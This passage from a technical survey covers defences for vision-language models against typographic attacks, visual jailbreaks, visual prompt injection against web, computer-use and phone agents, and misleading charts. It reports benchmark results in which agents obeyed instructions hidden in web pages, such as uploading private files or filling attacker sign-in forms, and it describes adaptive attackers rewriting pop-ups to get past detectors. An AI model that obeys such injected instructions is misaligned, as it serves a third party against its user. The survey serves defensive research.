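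*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) applies a similar idea to the encoders of current VLMs. Many of these have no summary vector, so the method analyses the first image vector instead. On RIO-Bench's attacked object questions, Qwen3-VL-4B improved only from 63.0% to 63.9%. The gain may be small because the word still reaches the language model through the other image vectors. Read-or-ignore training raised the larger Qwen3-VL-8B by 26 points on multiple-choice questions, although some of that probably came from the shortcut with the options.

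A defender with no access to the model's weights can still change the prompt. Waseda and colleagues tested a two-step prompt that has the model describe the image's visual features, then answer the question using that description. This doubled the running time. On multiple-choice questions about objects in attacked images, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 73.8% for Llama-3.2-Vision but fell from 72.4% to 64.0% for Qwen3-VL.

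| Defence | What the defender must be able to change | Reading text in images |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | CLIP's output vectors | Suppressed on purpose, though the original vectors remain available |
| PAINT | The vision encoder's weights | No figures in Azuma and Matsui's comparison |
| Defense-Prefix | The text encoder's input | Image vectors unchanged |
| Dyslexify | The vision encoder's attention heads | Weakened on purpose |
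| Concept localisation | The inner workings of the vision encoder | Clean RIO-Bench accuracy changed by −0.3% to +0.6% |
| Two-step prompt | Only the prompt | Worse in five of six models |
| Ignore-text training | The VLM's weights | Worse in all six models |
| Read-or-ignore training | The VLM's weights | At most 3.4 points worse on clean images |

Read-or-ignore training has the best evidence for VLMs that have to read signs or documents, and training only the language model component gives most of the benefit. A CLIP classifier that never needs to read can use Dyslexify, which takes less effort. Users of a closed model can change only the prompt, so they may gain more from switching to a model that already does well on handwritten labels.

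## Images that carry instructions or undo refusals

A misleading label makes a model report something false. An image can also contain instructions to the model, and an altered image can make it answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. A defender can train on these images too, but the correct response is no longer a description of the picture, and it differs between the two attacks.

### Two attacks with different victims

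In a visual jailbreak, the user is the attacker and supplies an image that makes the model more likely to produce content its developer trained it to withhold. In visual prompt injection, the user is the victim of a third party, such as an advertiser or the sender of an email, who places instructions where the model will process them while performing a task for the user.

Models should be trained to refuse jailbreaks, but to carry on with the user's task when they encounter an injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest television, and the agent gives up because an advertisement contains a command. The agent hasn't obeyed the command, but the user still doesn't have an answer, and anyone who can buy an advertisement can stop the agent the same way.

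In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) treat refusing harmful content and following instructions as separate behaviours, both weaker when the words appear in an image. A model may answer a harmful request shown in an image but refuse the same request as text. Researchers usually attribute this to developers doing most safety training on text. But given two conflicting harmless instructions, one as text and one in an image, a model usually follows the text. Training that fixes one of these behaviours may therefore not improve the other.

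### Teaching a model to refuse

The min-max objective needs two changes for jailbreaks. The correct answer becomes a refusal, and a second term preserves useful answers to harmless requests:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(q,r)}\left[\max_{x \in S}\ -\log P_\theta(r \mid x, q)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)}\left[-\log P_\theta(y \mid x, q)\right]$$

In the first term, q is a harmful request, r is a refusal and S is the set of images the attacker may use. The second term, weighted by λ, averages over harmless images and questions with their ordinary answers y. Without the second term, a model could minimise the loss by refusing everything. The attack success rate doesn't measure this failure, so tests should also include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a question about storing household chemicals safely.

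When the jailbreak is faint optimised noise, S is a perturbation budget, and training against ordinary pixel attacks may already help. Malik and colleagues tested this by pairing harmful prompts with images that had been optimised, with full access to the model, to draw out toxic text. Their LLaVA models with robust encoders produced substantially less toxic text at every attack strength tested, although the models had no training on jailbreaks.

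The likely reason is that a robust encoder limits the effect of the noise, so the language model receives a harmful request with a nearly ordinary image and its existing safety training still works. However, less toxic text is weaker evidence than a correct refusal, because a harmless but irrelevant answer also counts as an improvement. A robust encoder is also unlikely to protect against a harmful request written legibly in the image, because a good encoder preserves legible text and would pass the request to the language model intact.

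Finding difficult examples of legible jailbreaks requires another search method. *Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (2025) alternates between training an attacker model and a defender model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its outputs. The attacker learns to write queries that get past the defender, exposing weaknesses for the defender's training to correct.

The attacker needs training because few of its attacks succeed without it. When it followed a prompt describing what to write, only 0.84% of its attacks succeeded against Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM. The same VLM failed far more often on existing sets of jailbreaks, at rates of 19.6% on a small version of JailBreakV-28k, 33.2% on FigStep and 67.3% on MM-SafetyBench. A defender using the prompted attacks would train almost entirely on requests it already refused. The attacker's success rate rose with each round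 of training.

This rise is good evidence that the method finds harder examples, but weaker evidence that the finished defender learns from them without becoming needlessly cautious. On MM-SafetyBench, two earlier defences had already cut the attack success rate from 67.3%, AdaShield to 33.8% and MLLM-Protector to 30.6%. A trained defender has to beat those figures to justify the extra training.

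### How often agents obey the page

Injected instructions are most dangerous when a model can act. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 306 web pages imitating Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. Each page contained a visible instruction to do something the user had not asked for, such as uploading a private file. The attacker knew neither the user's task nor how the agent worked.

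Cao and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. Computer-use agents look at screenshots and can control the whole machine, including its files. Browser-use agents work only on the web and can also read a page's underlying code. The table gives the percentage of attacks in which the agent completed the attacker's task.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
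| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser use | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser use | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |

The newer Claude model was more vulnerable than the older one on the three sites that used pop-ups. Sonnet 3.5 explicitly recognised the attack about two thirds of the time on Booking and BBC, but both models recognised it less than 16% of the time in email. A warning in the system prompt lowered the attack's success rate for some combinations of model and site and raised it for others.

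Phones have the same problem. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *GhostEI-Bench*, inserted deceptive overlays and text messages while agents were operating Android apps. Their vulnerability rate leaves out cases in which the agent failed through its own incompetence:

$$\text{vulnerability rate} = \frac{\text{full successes} + \text{partial successes}}{\text{all cases} - \text{failures unrelated to the attack}}$$

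Suppose an agent falls for 40 of 110 attacks and gets lost in another 20 cases. The vulnerability rate excludes those 20, so it is 40/90, or 44%, although only 36% of all attacks succeeded. For many of the models tested, the rate was between 40% and 55%. These figures also cover some harmful requests from the user, which the agent should refuse.

Leaving out the agent's own failures matters when comparing an agent before and after training, because if training makes the agent worse at using a computer, fewer attacks will succeed and it will appear safer. Cao and colleagues found, for example, that UI-TARS, a model trained to operate screens, tried to follow the injected instructions but wasn't capable enough to complete them.

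### Building a training example

A VPI-Bench case contains the user's request, a page with the inserted instruction, the state of the computer and the attacker's objective. This is enough for a test. A training example also needs the correct next action, as in this illustration:

| User's task | What the screenshot shows | Correct next action |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cheapest 55-inch television | A shop's home page | Search for televisions |
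| Find the cheapest 55-inch television | The same page with a notice telling the agent to upload a file | Close the notice |
| Find the cheapest 55-inch television | The same page with an ordinary cookie banner | Dismiss the banner |
| Sign in and check my last order | The shop's own sign-in form | Fill in the form |

Only the second row contains an attack. The other three rows keep the agent from learning that every notice is hostile or that it should never sign in. They serve the same purpose as the questions about text in read-or-ignore training, which kept models able to read.

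Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, describe a screenshot agent as a function π that chooses an action from the prompt p, the history h of earlier screenshots and actions, and the current screenshot. In the same notation, training on an altered screenshot x′ with correct action a* would minimise

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid p,\, h,\, x')$$

The agent's own action on the clean page is a convenient source of a*, but it doesn't work if, for example, a notice covers the search box. The defender then has to replace the copied action with one that closes the notice and check that the remaining steps still complete the task.

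In tests by Cao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when it was asked to reply to emails, but in only 16.7% when it was asked to summarise them. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send another one seems to be part of the job. Training pages should therefore include many instructions that resemble the user's task, since an agent can dismiss unrelated ones more easily.

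Training examples should also vary in when the instruction appears. Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable to attacks in the first screenshot, while Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to later ones. An agent trained only on attacks in the first screenshot might learn to resist them at the start of a task but not afterward.

### What developers' own training has achieved

According to Cao and colleagues, Anthropic fine-tunes its Claude models to resist adversarial instructions and adds a separate protective layer to its computer-use system. Their description covers injected instructions in general and doesn't specify how much of the training used screenshots rather than text. Resistance to one may not carry over fully to the other.

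Cao and colleagues credit these defences with partial success because attack success rates stayed below 60% on every site for computer-use agents, but often reached 100% for browser-use agents, which lacked the defences. The results for Sonnet 3.7 make this explanation doubtful. Both systems used the same model, so its fine-tuning presumably protected it in both. Compared with the browser-use system, attacks on the computer-use system succeeded much less often on Amazon, Booking and BBC, but almost equally often in email and nearly three times as often on Messenger.

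Both systems use the same trained model, so the training can't explain differences between them. The protective layer might, but the two systems also had different test cases and received different information about each page. A fair test would run the same model on the same pages with and without the injection training, and separately with and without the protective layer.

Retraining models to ignore injected instructions is an established defence for text. However, *Render Before Reading* notes that a strong enough attacker can get past essentially all existing defences, including retraining, by adapting to them.

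### Trained detectors against adaptive attackers

A defender who can't retrain an agent can train a separate detector to inspect each page. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors with other defences on 360 attack pages. The pages use harmless-looking pop-ups that ask the agent to prove it is human, sign in or grant a permission, as many real websites do. Clicking the button opens the attacker's page or starts a download, and the screenshot doesn't show where the button leads.

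The fixed attack uses the same wording against every defence. In the adaptive attack, a language model receives a description of the defence and rewrites the notice after each failure, for up to ten attempts per page. It may also change the background, but it has no access to the defence's weights. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent typed into the attacker's sign-in form, granted a permission or requested a file before any alarm. The agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B in every row.

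| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | – | 92.0 | – |
| WARD-2B (trained detector) | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| Image-embedding classifier (trained detector) | 89.3 | 95.6 | 92.0 | 96.9 |
| SnapGuard (measures visual complexity and looks for suspicious wording) | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
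| DeAction (checks each action against the task) | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |

The trained detectors had already failed against the fixed attack. WARD-2B is a small VLM trained to classify pages as malicious or harmless, and its developers had hardened it against adaptive attacks on text. It let through 87.0% of attacks on the browser agent, and the attacker's adaptation added only five points. However, it stopped all of VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which state the malicious task openly. Its training seems to have taught it to recognise openly malicious instructions, which the pages in this attack don't contain.

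SnapGuard had the best results against fixed attacks but lost most of its protection once the attacker adapted. Nearly all its alarms came from a check for screenshots with unusually little visual variation. This check has no trained parameters, only a threshold set from harmless pages. An attacker who can put a busy background behind the notice can probably avoid triggering the check.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The fine-tuned detector stopped all the attacks, but its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot agent and to 76.7% for the browser agent. It also raised false alarms on more than 40% of the harmless pop-ups based on VPI-Bench, where the original detector had raised none. It probably learned to treat almost any pop-up as an attack.

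False alarms at this rate would make the detector nearly useless in practice, and users would soon switch it off. If an agent meets 1,000 pop-ups and ten are malicious, a detector that catches all ten but wrongly flags 38.9% of the rest would raise about 395 alarms, of which only 2.5% would be real.

Even the complete protection is uncertain. The starting figures in this comparison, 87.0% and 91.5%, come from the fixed attack, so the result doesn't show how well the retrained detector would work against an attacker who adapted to it. The detector had also trained on pages from the same benchmark.

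Adding harmless pop-ups to the training data might remove many of the false alarms, but not all of them. If an attacker copies a shop's genuine sign-in notice exactly, the two screenshots are identical. A detector given only the screenshot must block both or allow both, however many examples it was trained on. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the address the button links to.

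None of the defences in this benchmark retrains the agent. An agent trained on examples like those above could check whether the task requires signing in at all, unlike a detector that judges only how a page looks. DeAction already uses the task in this way and was the strongest defence for the browser agent under adaptive attack, but it also raised alarms in 43 of that agent's 60 runs on harmless pages, so relevance to the task is difficult to judge.

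The benchmark provides little evidence about the largest commercial agents because its agents use open models with at most 30 billion parameters. The undefended Qwen model followed the instructions in about nine in ten attacks. Keeping a model private may not protect it, however, since pages that had succeeded against Qwen also succeeded, unchanged, against two models from other families in 84% to 95% of runs on average.

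### Teaching a model to obey images

Ordinary training can make models more vulnerable to injection. *Render Before Reading* first tested six VLMs on pairs of conflicting instructions, such as replying in French or in German, with one instruction in text and the other in an image. The models were between two and 300 times more likely to follow the text. They could read the images well, and nearly always followed an image's instruction when it was the only one.

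The researchers used this preference to build a defence called Pictionary. Before an agent reads a web page or email, a program converts the text into an image, so any instruction inside it has less influence on the agent. The user's request stays as text.

Pictionary was tested against a pool of attacks from two automated methods and 144 hours of work by human experts. An attack counted as successful if anything in the pool worked. On banking tasks, Pictionary reduced the success rate from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the rate fell only from 100% to 97.8%.

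The preference for text seems to come from instruction tuning, the training stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. Attacks in text succeeded against Qwen3.5-9B 2.4% of the time before this stage and 69.0% afterwards. The success rate of attacks in images rose only from 0% to 4.8%. The usual training examples give instructions as text and present images as material to describe.

To test this explanation, the researchers converted the prompts in an ordinary instruction dataset into images and fine-tuned three open models to follow them. The data contained no attacks, but afterwards injected instructions in images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. The models had learned to treat words in a picture as instructions, including words placed there by an attacker.

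Training an agent to operate screens may remove its accidental protection, because the agent has to respond to buttons, forms and notices. The experiment doesn't show that this loss is inevitable, since the training data included no images whose instructions the model should ignore. Read-or-ignore training suggests that adding such images, and making the right response depend on the user's request, could prevent the loss. A useful next experiment would repeat the fine-tuning with injected instructions in half the examples, where the target answer carries out the user's original task.

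Pictionary can't replace this training for a screenshot agent. Pictionary defends a model by converting text into images, but the agent's input is already an image that contains the attacker's instruction.

### Resistance and permissions

Training changes how likely an agent is to obey an injected instruction, and a low probability can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

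$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. In SnapGuard's results, the success rate against the browser agent rose from 15.9% to 80.6% with at most ten attempts per page.

By contrast, the strength of a limit on what the agent may do doesn't depend on how the model interprets an image. If the software around the agent blocks all file uploads, no image can make the agent upload a file unless the software has a bug or someone has configured it badly. *Render Before Reading* notes that controls outside the model can give stronger guarantees, some of them provable, but take more work to build.

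For the television task, the agent only needs to read and click on the shop's own site. A rule that blocks every other address would stop all three types of attack in the web-agent benchmark, since the false sign-in forms, permission pages and downloads all come from addresses the attacker controls. The browser has the destination address even though the screenshot doesn't show it. Because the rule depends only on the address, it would also let genuine notices through, which the retrained detector often failed to do.

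Permissions help less when the attack and the task require the same action. An agent that replies to emails must be able to send them, so sending can't be banned outright. Gemini's results on email suggest that models are also most easily misled in these cases. Cao and colleagues propose that the operating system distinguish an agent's actions from a person's and require extra verification for the risky ones. For email, this could mean asking the user to approve any recipient who isn't already in the conversation. Training would still be useful against attacks that this check doesn't stop, such as one that changes what the agent writes to an approved recipient.

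## Training against altered scenes and misleading charts

An attacker can also deceive a model without using false words, commands or optimised noise in the image. Adding an object near a dog may lead the model to the wrong answer, and so may plotting true numbers on a badly chosen axis. To train against either, a defender needs many altered images whose correct answers have not changed. This is harder to guarantee when a scene is redrawn than when a word is printed on the image.

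### Making the first distractors

The main method for altered scenes is Adversarial Opponent Training (AOT), which Bao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). It trains two models against each other. The attacker is an image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, and the defender is a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Off-the-shelf image editors are poor at generating adversarial images. For a question about where a bicycle was relative to a boat, Qwen-Image-Edit added a bicycle, which made the question invalid. Bao and colleagues therefore built a seed dataset to train the editor on what counts as a distractor.

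1. Place a photograph on a larger canvas and have an image model paint the surroundings. The instructions for this must not mention the objects in the question.
2. Discard the result if it looks like a collage, looks artificial, or contains more copies of those objects than before.
3. Keep only images about which the defender answers correctly.
4. Have a larger VLM propose a distractor and a box to put it in. Reject the proposal if the box overlaps an object in the question, or if the description contains that object's name.
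5. Paint the distractor into the box and ask the question again. Keep the image only if the defender now answers wrongly.

The third and fifth steps are meant to select distractors that cause the error, since the defender was right before the edit and wrong after it. But a model that is close to guessing may change its answer after any edit, so the errors on some of the selected images probably come from general uncertainty instead.

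### Checking that the answer survives the edit

Suppose the question is whether the dog on the steps is left or right of the flowerpot. The fourth step only matches words, so it rejects a distractor described as "a second flowerpot" but accepts "a clay planter with geraniums". The picture would then contain two flowerpots, perhaps one on each side of the dog, and the stored answer might no longer be right.

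Once the attacker starts training, AOT checks its edits with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two image patches a and b:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² is the variance of its brightness, σ_ab is the covariance between the patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. Identical patches score 1. AOT compares the area around each object in the question before and after the edit, and rejects the edit if any area scores below 0.3.

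That threshold is low. If an edit leaves a patch's average brightness and variance unchanged, SSIM is roughly the correlation between the old and new pixels, so an object can change a good deal and still pass. A stricter threshold might reject too many harmless edits, because an image editor tends to alter the whole picture slightly.

SSIM also doesn't measure changes outside the boxes, so the reward doesn't penalise them. An attacker that confused the defender by adding a second flowerpot there would get the full reward, though the seed data discourage such edits.

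Bao and colleagues report no human check of how many finished images still match their stored answers. A defender who uses this method could have people answer the questions for a few hundred edited images without seeing the stored answers. How often the two sets of answers differ would give a rough estimate of the share of training examples that teach the model an error.

### The reward and the three rounds

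The attacker learns by reinforcement learning, with one of three rewards for each edit.

| Result of the edit | Reward |
|---|---|
| An object in the question scores below 0.3 on SSIM | 0 |
| The objects pass, but the defender answers correctly at least once in two attempts | 0.2 |
| The objects pass, and the defender answers wrongly both times | 1.0 |

The small reward encourages the attacker to keep making valid edits before it has learned to make effective ones. Bao and colleagues ask the defender the question twice to exclude lucky successes, but the defender answers without random sampling, so its second answer will nearly always match the first.

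A different test selects the edited images for the defender's training. The defender's previous version answers each question ten times, now with random sampling, and the image is kept only if three to seven answers are correct.

This range suits DAPO, the reinforcement learning method used to train the defender. DAPO samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them. When the reward is 0 or 1 and the model answers correctly with probability p, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). It is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.21 at 30% or 70%, and only 0.09 at 90%.

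The lower limit may also remove some images whose stored answer has become wrong. If an edit moves the flowerpot to the other side of the dog, a competent defender will usually give the new answer, so few of its ten attempts will match the stored one.

Each round begins by training the attacker on 300 new images against a frozen copy of the defender. The improved attacker then edits images, and the defender trains on a selection of them. The defender gets 0.8 for a correct answer and another 0.2 if the answer is also in the expected format. The next round starts from this new defender. AOT therefore renews its examples once per round, which places it between training on a fixed dataset and strict adversarial training.

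The attacker's seed data contained only added objects, but the attacker also learned to remove objects, replace them and make faint changes to pixels. In one image it turned a blue suitcase red. That edit changes the right answer to a question about the suitcase's colour, but not to a question about its location.

### How much of the gain comes from attacked images

Bao and colleagues also trained the defender on clean images, which lets readers estimate how much the attacks added. VStar and HRBench test whether a model can find small details in large photographs, and HRBench does this at two resolutions. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are absent. Its results are F1 scores, and the other figures are accuracy in per cent.

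| Training | VStar | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.01 | 64.12 | 64.88 | 77.12 |
| Clean data | 74.79 | 71.75 | 70.62 | 79.75 |
| AOT, round 1 | 75.63 | 71.38 | 69.38 | 80.07 |
| AOT, round 2 | 77.31 | 72.00 | 69.88 | 80.35 |
| AOT, round 3 | 80.25 | 72.38 | 71.50 | 80.00 |

The attacked images add much to the gains from clean data only on VStar. Clean data alone accounts for 3.78 of the 9.24 points AOT gained there (41%), and the attacked images add the other 5.46. On HRBench-4K, clean data accounts for 7.63 of the 8.26 points (92%). The pattern is similar on HRBench-8K, where the model trained on clean data was still ahead of AOT after two rounds.

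Even that gain was measured on few questions. The percentages are consistent with a 238-question version of VStar, on which AOT answered 13 more questions correctly than the model trained on clean data. A single score near 78% on that version has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that error suggests, because both models answered the same questions.

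Bao and colleagues also don't report repeated runs. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) warns that a single run can mislead about how well reinforcement learning works, and recommends reporting several. Bao and colleagues don't say whether the clean-data model trained for as many steps as the three rounds of AOT, so longer training could explain part of the remaining gap.

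AOT does better in the HRBench-4K breakdown than the overall score suggests. On questions about several objects, it scored 61.00%, compared with 58.25% for the model trained on clean data. On questions about a single object, it did worse, at 83.75% compared with 85.25%. AOT trained on relations between objects, so a gain concentrated in questions about several objects would be expected.

A larger problem is that none of these tests, including the difficult VStar and HRBench, contains images altered to mislead the defender. Higher scores on those two suggest better perception of crowded scenes, which may well help against distractors. Bao and colleagues could have measured resistance directly by training a new attacker against the finished defender and comparing its success rate with its success rate against the model trained on clean data.

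Scores on five tests of general ability rose after training. The largest gain was on the development set of MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, where accuracy rose from 20.67% to 25.33%. This gain needs caution because most MMMU questions are multiple-choice, usually with four options, so the starting score was no better than guessing. The reward for correct formatting may have raised the score by helping the model give answers that the scoring program could read.

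### Whether the training images overlap with the test

Bao and colleagues took their seed photographs from what they call the VStar spatial relation dataset, and VStar is also their main test. They cite Wu and Xie (2023) for both and don't say whether they removed the test photographs from the training data. If test photographs were among the seeds, the defender would have trained on extended versions of them.

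AOT's training samples probably did not all come from VStar's test photographs. The VStar benchmark has 191 photographs, and only 76 of its questions concern spatial relations. AOT used 300 different training samples in each of its three rounds, so it needed at least 900. Getting that many from 76 photographs would have required about a dozen extended versions of each. It is more plausible that AOT used a larger collection, though that collection might still include some of the test photographs.

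On the spatial questions, the untrained model and the model trained on clean data both answered 56 of 76 correctly, and AOT answered 60. If the clean training images included the test photographs and that model had memorised them, its score should have risen on these questions first. Instead, its whole gain came from questions about objects' attributes, such as colour.

This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of the gain, but doesn't rule out some overlap. Anyone with the data could easily check for overlap by using a program to search each training image for each test photograph, because the extended images still contain the original photographs.

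### Which altered images help

After the second round, Bao and colleagues tried different ways of selecting the training images.

| Training images | VStar | HRBench-4K |
|---|---|---|
| Three to seven correct answers in ten, with SSIM check | 77.31 | 72.00 |
| All attacked images | 76.47 | 70.75 |
| Easiest only | 76.47 | 71.00 |
| Hardest only | 73.11 | 69.88 |
| Three to seven correct answers, no SSIM check | 77.31 | 70.75 |

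Training only on the hardest images lowered VStar accuracy by 4.20 points, to below the 74.79% reached with clean data. Bao and colleagues conclude that examples that are too difficult can harm training. Wrong stored answers may be another cause, because edits that change the right answer would be concentrated among the hardest images. Checking a sample of those images by hand would help distinguish the two explanations.

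The other differences on VStar are two questions or none, too small to rank the methods. On HRBench-4K, every alternative did worse than training on clean data, which gave 71.75%. Poorly selected attacked images can therefore be less useful than ordinary ones.

Bao and colleagues also compared AOT with fixed datasets. Two came from work by Ming Liu, Hao Chen and colleagues (2025), which placed visual distractions in images using methods labelled "add" and "insert". A third used Yue Yang and colleagues' (2024) harder versions of existing test questions. All the models trained with the same reinforcement learning method.

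| Fixed dataset | VStar | HRBench-4K | HRBench-8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add" distractions | 73.11 | 66.88 | 66.25 |
| "Insert" distractions | 74.79 | 67.12 | 66.13 |
| Both kinds of distraction | 76.05 | 67.12 | 66.75 |
| Harder test questions | 70.17 | 64.88 | 64.88 |

On VStar, the model trained on the combined distractions scored slightly higher than the one trained on clean data, but on HRBench-4K it scored 4.63 points lower. Bao and colleagues present AOT's lead over these fixed datasets as evidence that examples should change as the model learns, but the datasets also differ from AOT's in their photographs and questions. A better comparison would train a model on only AOT's first-round images for as long as all three rounds take.

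The transfer experiment trained other models on the images made against Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For those models, the images were a prepared dataset, so the results show that prepared images can work well.

| Model | VStar, untrained | VStar, clean data | VStar, AOT images | HRBench-4K, untrained | HRBench-4K, clean data | HRBench-4K, AOT images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73.11 | 77.31 | 81.51 | 70.62 | 74.75 | 77.12 |
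| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.99 | 81.93 | 86.55 | 70.25 | 75.88 | 77.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.82 | 38.24 | 42.44 | 46.62 | 46.75 | 50.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 51.26 | 53.78 | 55.88 | 57.88 | 60.12 | 63.25 |

Training on AOT's images beat training on clean data in all eight comparisons, by 2.1 to 4.6 points on VStar and 1.6 to 4.0 on HRBench-4K. These gains are the best evidence that the attacked images help, because one lucky training run couldn't produce all eight. They also suggest that a defender doesn't need to run the whole contest for every model, since a misleading object made for one VLM, unlike pixel noise, still seems useful for training another.

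### True numbers, misleading charts

Answers about charts are easier to check than answers about edited scenes, because a program can calculate the right answer from the data table. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2025) used this in *The Perils of Chart Deception* to build a benchmark of 1,600 charts. Half are ordinary charts, and the other half show the same data with one of eight misleading designs. The questions contain no hint of deception, and the model chooses from seven ordered options, ranging, for example, from "strong decrease" to "strong increase".

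Upside-down axes, on which a rising line appears to fall, significantly changed the answers of all ten models tested. Stretched or flattened charts affected nine models, and truncated axes affected seven. But this test counts any consistent change, even one that brings the model closer to the right answer.

The same group addressed this in a larger study, *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026). They collected 32,000 responses from ten models, which answered each question once directly and once with a remedy. Their deception score measures how much further from the right answer the misleading design moves a model:

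$$\text{deception score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(|M_i-G_i|-|O_i-G_i|\right)$$

For each of N pairs of charts, G is the number of the right option, O is the model's choice for the ordinary chart and M is its choice for the misleading one. For the town with 5,200 dogs and 5,000 cats, the right option might be number 2, a slight difference. If a model chooses 2 on the ordinary chart and 5 on the misleading one, whose axis starts at 4,900, the pair contributes 3. If it chooses 5 both times, the pair contributes 0, because the model misread both charts equally.

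A low deception score can therefore come from a weak model. Qwen3-VL-2B scored exactly 0 for truncated axes, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.66. The study gives no test statistic for the smaller model, probably because its answers to the two versions never differed. A defender should report accuracy on ordinary charts alongside the deception score.

### Extracting the data before answering

The remedy in the 2026 study requires no training. The model first writes a structured description of the chart, including its data values, axis ranges and axis directions. It then answers the question using both this description and the image. The instructions don't mention deception.

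| Model | Answering directly | With the extracted description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.251 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.638 | 0.513 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.621 | 0.365 |

The method helped eight of the ten models and made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-2B slightly worse. Mahbub and colleagues compared 50 examples from the two Gemini models and found that Flash sometimes extracted the wrong values and sometimes identified an upside-down axis but still answered from the slope of the line. Inverted axes remained a serious problem for GPT-4o even with the method, which lowered its score from 1.97 to 1.35.

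*Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods that need no retraining. Two were effective, answering from a table extracted from the chart and redrawing the chart, and they raised accuracy by up to 19.6 points. Neither is reliable for every model. When another group later tried them on Qwen3-VL-8B, answering from the table raised accuracy by only 3.6 points and redrawing the chart lowered it by 1.3.

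These remedies work only if the chart still shows the information needed. If the axis starting at 4,900 is numbered, a model can read the numbers and work out the true difference. If someone also deletes the numbers, the right answer is in the data table but no longer in the picture. Training on such a chart with the answer from the table would teach the model to guess. Before adding a chart to the training set, the defender should check that a careful person can answer from the image, or accept "cannot be determined" as the right answer.

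### Training on misleading charts

*Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined extraction with training. Its system, ChartCynics, enlarges the axes, title and legend to look for anything unusual, and separately extracts the chart's text and numbers. A Qwen3-VL-8B model then weighs both sets of findings and answers.

The training data come from Misleading ChartQA, a set of over 3,000 examples with 21 kinds of misleading design that *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced. A larger model with access to the true data wrote 5,238 chains of reasoning that used only evidence visible in the chart, covering 2,619 of the examples. The smaller model first learned to imitate these chains, then went through reinforcement learning, which gave 1 point for a right answer and deducted 2 for the answer suggested by the misleading design. The table gives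 percentages on 305 test questions from the same dataset.

| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Correct | Misled by the design |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 45.57 | 40.00 |
| In ChartCynics, untrained | 60.66 | 24.26 |
| After imitation | 68.52 | 15.08 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.43 | 11.15 |

About half of the 28.9-point improvement came from the system around the model and half from training. The total may be somewhat overstated, since a separate comparison in the same study lists the standard model at 52.13%.

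ChartCynics also improved accuracy on 110 misleading charts from other sources, from 35.45% for the model on its own to 64.55% for the trained system. The untrained system scored 47.47%, but that figure fits 99 charts rather than 110, which suggests that 11 results are missing. Depending on those results, training added between 12 and 22 points, which is a useful gain even at the low end.

However, penalizing the misleading answer may teach a model to reject correct answers on ordinary charts, where the answer that the picture suggests is usually right. Zhang and colleagues tested for this on 122 ordinary charts and found 94.26% accuracy, but they used the untrained system, so the trained version needs the same test before anyone relies on it.

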